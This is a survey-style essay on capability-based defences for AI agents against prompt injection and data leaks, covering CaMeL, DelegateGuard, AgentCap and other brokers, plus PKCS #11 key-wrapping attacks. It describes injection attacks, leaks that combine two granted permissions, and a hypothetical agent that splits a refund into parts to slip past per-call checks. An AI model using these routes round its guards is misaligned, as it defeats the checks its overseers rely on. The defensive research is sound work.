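The confinement objection draws heavily on an argument Boebert published in 1984. He described a system with a secret level and a public level, in which secret programs may read public memory but not write to it. A public program has a capability for writing to public memory and stores it there. A secret program can read that capability and use it to leak secrets into public memory.

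Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept that this defeats the system Boebert described. But the attack works only if a program that can read data from memory can also read capabilities from it, and most capability systems keep data and capabilities apart. In those systems, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has one that lets her contact Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, neither can pass capabilities to the other. Shapiro had an interest in the debate because he had built one of the systems they cite, but the reply also rests on a formal verification. The verification covers how capabilities spread, but a confined program might still leak information through its effect on the computer's load, as Lampson had warned.

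Both objections do hold when capabilities work like ordinary keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. A macaroon is a string of characters, so an AI agent that can send text can send a copy of its macaroon. Designs for agents therefore usually keep such tokens away from the model, tie them to a particular holder, or both.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, protects an agent from prompt injection by planning its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but these capabilities differ from the kind described in 1966. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes CaMeL's definition: "tags assigned to each individual value". A tag records facts about a value but doesn't itself give anyone the right to use anything.

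Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. In the shop, a refund would proceed as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the shop's instructions, but not the customer's message, and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts particular values, such as the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the parties allowed to read it.
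4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction in the message might make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a step, because the privileged model never sees the instruction. The shop could also write a policy that refuses a refund unless the order number came from its own records. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a related guarantee in a small formal language: changing data that a program labels as untrusted can't affect any value that the program's tests treat as trusted.

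This protection limits the tasks an agent can complete, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that such designs can't complete a task whose steps appear only in untrusted data. For example, an agent couldn't follow repair instructions in a supplier's email if the choice of tools depended on them. Tallam and Miller report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They attribute many of the failures to its default rule, which blocks any tool call whose inputs depend on untrusted data. They also warn that the number of times a loop runs, or whether an error occurs, can reveal a private value, much as a security module's error messages did.

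*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but a more recent test found a larger drop in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points, so the drop may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

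CaMeL also assumes that the shop's instructions and the privileged model are trustworthy, so it guards against misled agents but not persistent ones. If the privileged model decides to pay a $240 claim in three parts, its program will contain three refund calls. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that each policy check covers only the current tool call and that CaMeL has no language for rules about a whole run.

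### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee for each agent doesn't extend to a group of agents, because data that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as a trusted instruction. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which can't depend on anything a tool returned, and a separate one for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. The interpreter enforces this separation and keeps the tags on values as they pass between agents.

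They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% average depends heavily on the choice of models, since the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. The 0.2% represents nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All nine exploited the gap that multi-CaMeL closes, which is a better reason to prefer it than the small drop in the success rate.

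The attacks came from an existing benchmark and did not adapt to the defence. The test also applied no data policies, so it measured only whether an attacker could change the agents' planned steps. Even with multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan the agents follow, so a false claim about a cracked kettle could still lead to a refund.

### Handles instead of keys

The design in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) is closer to the older meaning of a capability. Its broker gives an agent a handle for a specific kind of action, such as sending a request in a set format to one web address. The handle works only in the session that received it, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. As in Hartman's proxy model, the broker itself adds the secret key.

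CapSeal applies stricter rules to SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. It runs the command itself, using an approved template, and checks that it has reached the right machine. A broker that signed whatever login requests the agent sent would give the agent a signing oracle, and Jin and colleagues thought that limits on such a signer would be hard to enforce.

The CapSeal paper compares CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its keys, using six scripted scenarios written for the paper. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, the other two systems revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three revealed the SSH key. The paper also tests whether an agent could use its keys for an unauthorised action. None of the systems allowed this, so the test doesn't show that CapSeal's handles limit misuse better than direct access does. The main finding,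 that an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have, applies to any broker that withholds keys.

### Tokens for chains of agents

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker handles tasks that pass from one agent to another. A person's approval produces the first token. Each time an agent delegates work, it asks the broker to exchange its token for a new one with less authority, a short lifetime and a link to the receiving agent's identity. A stolen copy is useless without that identity. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a model.

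This is less flexible than a plain macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone, but it addresses copying. It depends on a reliable way to identify each agent. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used a stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected.

They report three other results:

- **Direct attacks.** The broker resisted 11 attacks that they had designed against it, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use an expired token.
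- **Forged tokens.** It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. A working signature check would reject practically all of these, so the test mainly rules out gross programming errors.
- **Reach of a compromised agent.** In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one unrestricted token.

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the last comparison depends on how many actions the simulated environment contains and how narrow its tasks are. The comparison shows that the broker enforced the limits in its tokens, but not that a company could write limits that narrow for real work. The tests did not use a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

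### DelegateGuard and the purpose of a grant

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, record more about each grant. It names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send data to. It also says how many more times agents may pass the work on. If *P* is an agent's grant and *C* is the one it wants to give a helper, DelegateGuard requires

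data(*C*) ⊆ data(*P*), operations(*C*) ⊆ operations(*P*), destinations(*C*) ⊆ destinations(*P*),

along with a purpose that falls within the original one and fewer remaining steps of delegation. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so a helper that starts work late can't act on a task the user has already called off.

In the main example for DelegateGuard, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent gives the formatting to a helper. A clause planted in the contract instructs the helper to send confidential terms to an outside address. The helper's grant lists only the reply to the user as a destination, so DelegateGuard blocks the transfer but still delivers the summary.

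DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in the first test and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe the result as a check that the code follows its rules, because every attack requested something the rules plainly forbade. Two small open models attempted the forbidden action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, which suggests a company shouldn't rely on such models to refuse.

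They also wrote a harder set of 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. Eighteen leaked data without a guard, and three did with DelegateGuard. A simple list of approved destinations also let three through, so DelegateGuard's more detailed grants gave no advantage on this measure. In ten further cases, an agent tried to act after cancellation or send the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them.

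These results depend on accurate grants and labels. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grants, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded. Their design calls for trusted software to label the data, but in the harder test the guard relied on the agent to declare the labels, and an agent could leave one out.

### AgentCap and the source of each value

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a separate signed token for every tool call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a token for checking the account balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, the system refuses the payment.

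AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal or other anomaly. Three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second and goes into a sandbox after the third. Normal activity raises the score by only 1% of its remaining distance from 1 each time.

The designers of CapSeal, the delegation broker and DelegateGuard chose all the attacks in their own tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did so for five small scenarios, in which AgentCap blocked every unauthorised action, but they also used two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

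| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks were not written to defeat AgentCap. Some of the remaining attacks only made the model write a misleading reply, which a guard on tools can't prevent. Others used a value the policy didn't restrict or a source it hadn't marked as untrusted.

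The policies also had an advantage that a company might lack, because they were written to fit a known set of legitimate tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao based them on the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and user tasks, included nothing about particular attacks, and fixed them before the test. A shop can't list its customers' future requests so precisely, so it would probably have to accept either looser rules or more refusals of legitimate requests.

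### Two valid capabilities and one withheld effect

Capabilities can determine whose authority a request uses, but an agent may combine two properly granted capabilities to do something it was not permitted to do. All three leaks in DelegateGuard's harder test happened this way. The agent's job required it to read a confidential report of a software vulnerability and to post a review comment that outsiders could see, and together these permissions let it publish the vulnerability.

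Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no guard of this kind can prevent such a leak. Suppose a guard's decision depends only on the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and history of delegation, and not on what the message contains or how long it is:

decision = *f*(holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination, delegation history).

The guard permits a harmless comment. A comment that contains the secret can have the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history, so *f* returns the same result and the guard permits it too. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret.

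The proposition applies only to approved destinations that outsiders can observe. When the researchers treated every approved destination as internal, DelegateGuard had no leaks. The proposition also doesn't rule out a guard that reads messages. The researchers recommend adding one for public destinations, but it would have to distinguish leaks from legitimate disclosures. In their tests of whole workflows, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak but let agents complete only 20% of ordinary tasks, because it also blocked messages to people entitled to the information.

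The proposition concerns secrets, but the same reasoning applies to the shop's refunds. If the gateway's decision depends only on the agent, the order and the amount, it can't distinguish a second $100 refund on an order from the first. This is true even if the token is unforgeable, short-lived and tied to one agent.

AgentCap addresses some combinations by letting a policy forbid an agent from holding certain capabilities in the same session. Before deployment, an analyzer checks every pair of capabilities for any that would give an agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out. It checked all 28 pairs in a customer service policy with eight capabilities and found none. It also found that no agent could ever use the capability for deleting a customer, because the policy required the agent to hold a second capability as well but forbade holding the two together.

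This works when an agent can do its job without one of the two capabilities. The code reviewer can't, since it has to both read the confidential report and post the comment. If three capabilities are harmful only when an agent holds all of them, AgentCap's policy language turns a ban on the combination into a ban on each pair, which could block legitimate work. Checking pairs also doesn't detect repeated refunds on one order, because the agent makes them all with the same capability.

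## Checking in advance what permitted requests add up to

AgentCap's analyzer looks for dangerous pairs of capabilities before an agent starts work, but a guard can also be an oracle through a longer chain of requests. Researchers who study security modules have a more general way to search for such chains, which they have used to find new attacks and to show that some repaired modules resist known attacks.

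### The closure method

The designer writes each permitted request as a rule that states what the agent needs and what it gets in return. The designer then lists what the agent has at the start and repeatedly applies every rule whose requirements are on the list, adding the results, until a round adds nothing new. The final list, called the closure, contains everything the agent can obtain under these rules. The guard is an oracle if the closure includes the withheld effect.

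Suppose an agent starts with P and Q, the withheld effect is W, and the guard permits four requests:

1. P gives R.
2. Q gives S.
3. R and S together give T.
4. T gives W.

The first round adds R and S, the second adds T, and the third adds W, so the guard is an oracle. No single request turns P or Q into W, so someone reviewing the rules one at a time could easily miss the chain. If the designer removes rule 3, the search stops at P, Q, R and S. The search always ends if the number of possible items is finite, because every round except the last adds at least one. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), which applies the method to AI tools, gives a limit of one round per possible item.

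The same toy example shows why checking agents separately isn't enough. An agent that has only P can reach R, and an agent that has only Q can reach S. If they share their results, they can reach W. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this can happen whenever a rule needs two things at once, and acknowledges that security researchers had studied such combinations for decades. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once, so a map of which single tool leads to which other tool would misdescribe many real tasks. The figure doesn't measure how many combinations are harmful.

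The result also depends on how the designer describes the items. If the online shop lists only "a refund on order 5512", a second refund adds nothing new and the search stops. If it lists totals instead, the search goes from $100 refunded on the order to $200, which is the withheld effect.

### Ten experiments on PKCS #11

Automatic searches for flaws in key management go back to Longley and Rigby in the early 1990s, and Bond's program for the Visa module worked similarly. PKCS #11 is harder to search because a caller can switch a key's permissions on and off. The simple method assumes that an agent keeps whatever it gains, so for PKCS #11 it could report an attack that needs two permissions the device never allows at the same time.

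Delaune, Kremer and Steel, in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11*, therefore wrote rules that track both what the caller knows and which permissions are on. They used a model checker, a program that explores every situation the rules can lead to. Their first experiments covered a device with a sensitive key and one other key, plus a key of the attacker's own. They added restrictions one at a time and kept the earlier ones in force:

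| Restriction added | What the model checker found |
|---|---|
| None beyond the manual's | Clulow's attack, in which the caller wraps a sensitive key and then decrypts the result |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt | A new attack, in which the caller encrypts a known key as data and imports the result as a wrapped key |
| No key may both encrypt and unwrap | Another new attack, in which the caller imports a second copy of a wrapping key and uses the copy to decrypt |
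| No key may both wrap and unwrap | No attack |

When Delaune and colleagues added public-key encryption, another of Clulow's attacks reappeared. They then tried the standard's labels for trusted keys, which let a protected key leave the device only when encrypted under a trusted key. The model checker found that a caller could export the trusted key encrypted under an ordinary key, learn its value and then use it to obtain the protected key. The attack disappeared once the trusted key had the same protection. Seven of the ten experiments ended in an attack.

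Most runs took seconds or a few minutes, but a result of "no attack" applied only to what the model contained. The model covered the main key-management commands of a 392-page standard and a handful of keys, and larger models often exceeded the computer's memory. It also treated encryption as unbreakable except where the researchers added specific weaknesses, so it could not find Clulow's attack, which searches through thousands of related keys. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan*, Steel later mentioned new attacks that used error messages, which the model's rules did not describe either.

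### Seventeen commercial devices

A model built from the standard may not match a real device, since manufacturers add their own restrictions and make mistakes. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Focardi, 2010) describes Tookan, a tool Focardi developed with Bortolozzo, Centenaro and Steel to deal with this. Tookan probes a device to work out what it allows, builds a model from the responses and searches the model for an attack. It then tries any attack it finds on the device, which exposes false alarms.

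Of 17 commercial devices, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions. According to the project's website, run by secgroup, a security group in Venice, every device that could export sensitive keys in encrypted form was vulnerable.

Some of the devices had software flaws instead of, or as well as, bad rules. Steel later gave results for 18 devices, of which ten were vulnerable. On three of the ten, the first attack Tookan found was the wrap-and-decrypt sequence, so the device was an oracle. Six others returned a sensitive key when asked, and one returned a key labelled unextractable, both of which the standard forbids.

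The researchers notified all the manufacturers at least five months before publication. RSA issued a security advisory and Aladdin sent a two-page response, but Steel reported little reaction from the others.

### Three patches that work only together

The team also repaired a software version of such a device, originally from IBM, and called the result CryptokiX. It offers three patches:

- **Conflicting permissions.** No key may have permission to wrap and decrypt at the same time.
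- **Permanent permissions.** A caller can't use a key for wrapping and then switch it to decrypting.
- **Wrapping format.** A wrapped key carries a record of its permissions, so a caller can't import it twice with different ones.

secgroup tested the patches against three versions of the wrap-and-decrypt attack. Each patch stopped one version and left the other two working. Only a device with all three patches resisted all three attacks. A manufacturer that tested a patch only against the attack that prompted it would have seen the patch succeed and could have sold a device that was still an oracle.

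Because a new wrapping format breaks compatibility, the 2010 work also included an alternative that needs no new cryptography. A newly generated key may either wrap and unwrap other keys or encrypt and decrypt data. An imported key may only unwrap and encrypt, because the device can't determine how the key was used elsewhere.

### A stronger attacker

Tookan found no attack on this alternative, but it searched only for ways to learn the device's own secret keys. Stanley-Oakes applied a stricter standard, which also requires the data the device encrypts to stay safe, even if an attacker has obtained some of the keys by other means. Stanley-Oakes calls the 2010 configuration secure in this sense in the paper's abstract, but the analysis in the paper shows that it fails. A caller can encrypt a known key as if it were data and then import the result. The device then holds a key that the caller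 knows, and may use it to protect someone else's data.

Stanley-Oakes repaired the configuration by forbidding callers to encrypt keys as data and by limiting which keys can wrap which others. The repaired version is provably secure as long as the underlying encryption is. The guarantee weakens quickly as a device holds more keys. With 1,000 keys, the proven limit on an attacker's chance of success is about eight billion times the limit for breaking the encryption itself, though the actual risk may be far smaller.

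The paper also examines Caml Crush, a program that refuses dangerous commands to a device, much as a tool gateway does. Its developers had adopted the 2010 rules but added a function for authenticating messages, which let a caller import the same key once for encryption and once for authentication. Some encryption and authentication methods are secure separately but completely insecure when they share a key, so the earlier analysis no longer covered Caml Crush.

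A filter like Caml Crush couldn't enforce the repaired rules either, because one of them depends on what a wrapped key contains after decryption, and only the device has access to that. The shop's gateway would have the same problem with a rule that depends on information only the payment provider has.

### Separating the users instead of removing commands

Companies that rent security modules in the cloud usually can't remove commands, because the provider has to support every application that follows the standard. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, keep the full command set and restrict the people who manage keys. Ordinary applications can send any command. Separate key managers create the trusted keys, and a security officer marks them as trusted. An application can use a trusted key but can't change its permissions.

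Focardi and Luccio modelled these rules in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that someone who controls an application can't extract the protected keys, however many keys, users or sessions there are. They also showed how to apply the rules to AWS's cloud service. The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow strict rules, such as never letting a trusted key decrypt data. It covers the main parts of the standard, which then had no guidance on preventing these attacks.

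The shop could adopt a similar separation by denying the agent access to the accounts that edit the gateway's rules. That would stop the agent from weakening the rules, but the shop would still have to check what the existing rules allow.

### What an algorithm can decide

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system their model describes. Commands in the model can create new programs and files, so the table of rights can grow without limit. These commands can imitate any computer program, using the table's cells as memory, and can leak a particular right exactly when that program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether the right can leak could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing had proved impossible.

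Despite the proof, the question can be answered for some systems, as the result for cloud modules shows. A designer can also make it answerable by restricting the rules. If commands can't create anything, the table has a finite number of possible arrangements, and an algorithm can in principle check them all. Delaune and colleagues similarly found that, in their model of PKCS #11, the question was undecidable with an unlimited supply of new keys and references to them, but decidable with a fixed supply.

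The take-grant model, from the 1970s, stays decidable even though its users can create new objects. It represents programs and files as points and rights as arrows between them. A program with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give the other any right it holds itself. The remaining rules only create objects or remove rights. Because rights can spread only along chains of take and grant arrows, an algorithm can decide whether one program could ever gain a right over another by searching for suitable paths, in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

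Many agents fall outside such restricted models because they can write and run their own code. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) applies the same kind of argument to tools that can run arbitrary programs, showing that no advance check can catch every tool that might cause a forbidden effect and also approve every tool that never will. A cautious check is still possible, but it will reject some harmless tools. For the shop, this would mean assuming that code in the sandbox might do anything the sandbox permits, without trying to predict which programs the agent will write.

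### From key commands to business tools

Checks that trace possible paths can work well outside cryptography. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) planted eight security holes in a trading application. A check of reachable code found all eight, while the existing search for forbidden names found two. For agents, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes analysing how permissions held by several agents could combine, so that a company can add approval steps where needed. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes extending advance checks to prompts, tool descriptions and memory settings, since each may look harmless alone.

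A case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026) combines a tool that reads database records with one that updates projects on GitHub. Each tool passes the initial review on its own, and the system refuses the combination only when the agent tries to update a project after reading the records. Checking what the two tools allow in combination would have revealed the problem before the agent started work.

The closure's accuracy depends on the list of rules, and companies often state their policies in ordinary language. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules that check an agent's tool calls. Its automatic verification found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. Nine of the rules relied on information that the tool doesn't receive. Such a rule would normally block the tool permanently, but in a version for the AgentDojo tests, a prohibition with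 this defect never took effect, so the call went through.

The verification in *NOMOS* compares names in the rules with names in the tool descriptions. It doesn't compare the rules with the policy, so it can't detect a well-formed rule that misstates the policy. For example, if the shop's policy allows $100 per order but the draft rule allows $100 per request, the rule could still pass because every name in it could be correct.

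Outside services can also change after the check. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examines tools whose code changes while their description stays the same, which a digital signature on the description wouldn't reveal. The proposed defence ties each request to the code that was authorised to carry it out when the agent formed the request. This covers changes made between then and when the request runs, but the shop would still need to repeat its analysis whenever a provider introduced a new version. Repeating it is quick if the rules are up to date, since the check in *NOMOS* takes milliseconds, but someone has to find out what the new version does.

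Some effects may not appear in any rule. If the shop lists only "sends an email" as the result of its email tool, the closure will miss whatever the recipient does next. A rule that an email may lead to any action its recipient can take would be safe but nearly useless, because the closure would contain almost everything the company's employees can do.

### Tracking combinations during the work

In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for coding agents that doesn't require a complete list of possible sequences. A program outside the model labels each agent and file by how trustworthy its sources are and whether it contains sensitive data. If an agent reads a secret and writes a file, the program labels the file "sensitive". If a second agent reads that file, the program gives it the same label and blocks it from sending data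 over the network. Only removal of the secret or a person's explicit approval can clear the label.

They compared three guards on 12 five-step attacks and 12 ordinary programming tasks:

| Guard | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each action separately | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Blocks most actions after any untrusted or sensitive input | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Tracks detailed labels across agents and files | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

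Only two of the four attacks that the first guard missed depended on earlier steps. In one, an agent ran a command after reading untrusted text, and in the other, two agents passed a secret through a shared file. In the remaining two attacks, the danger was inside a single file, either an archive that would write outside its folder or a disguised program. A guard that inspected files could have caught these without a record of earlier steps.

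The sample is also small, and Hegelich and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves. A guard that missed a fifth of such attacks would still stop all 12 about one time in 15. The tests used prepared requests instead of a live agent. In a separate test of single actions, the system initially stopped 124 of 132 attacks. It stopped all 132 only after the researchers added five rules based on the attacks it had missed.

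The system relaxes the label on outside text once an agent has summarised it, so that ordinary work remains possible. The agent may then edit files and run isolated tests, but it still can't use the network or run arbitrary commands. A planted instruction could survive in the summary and influence those edits. The labels also would not stop a second $100 refund on the same order, because they record where data came from, not how much money has moved.
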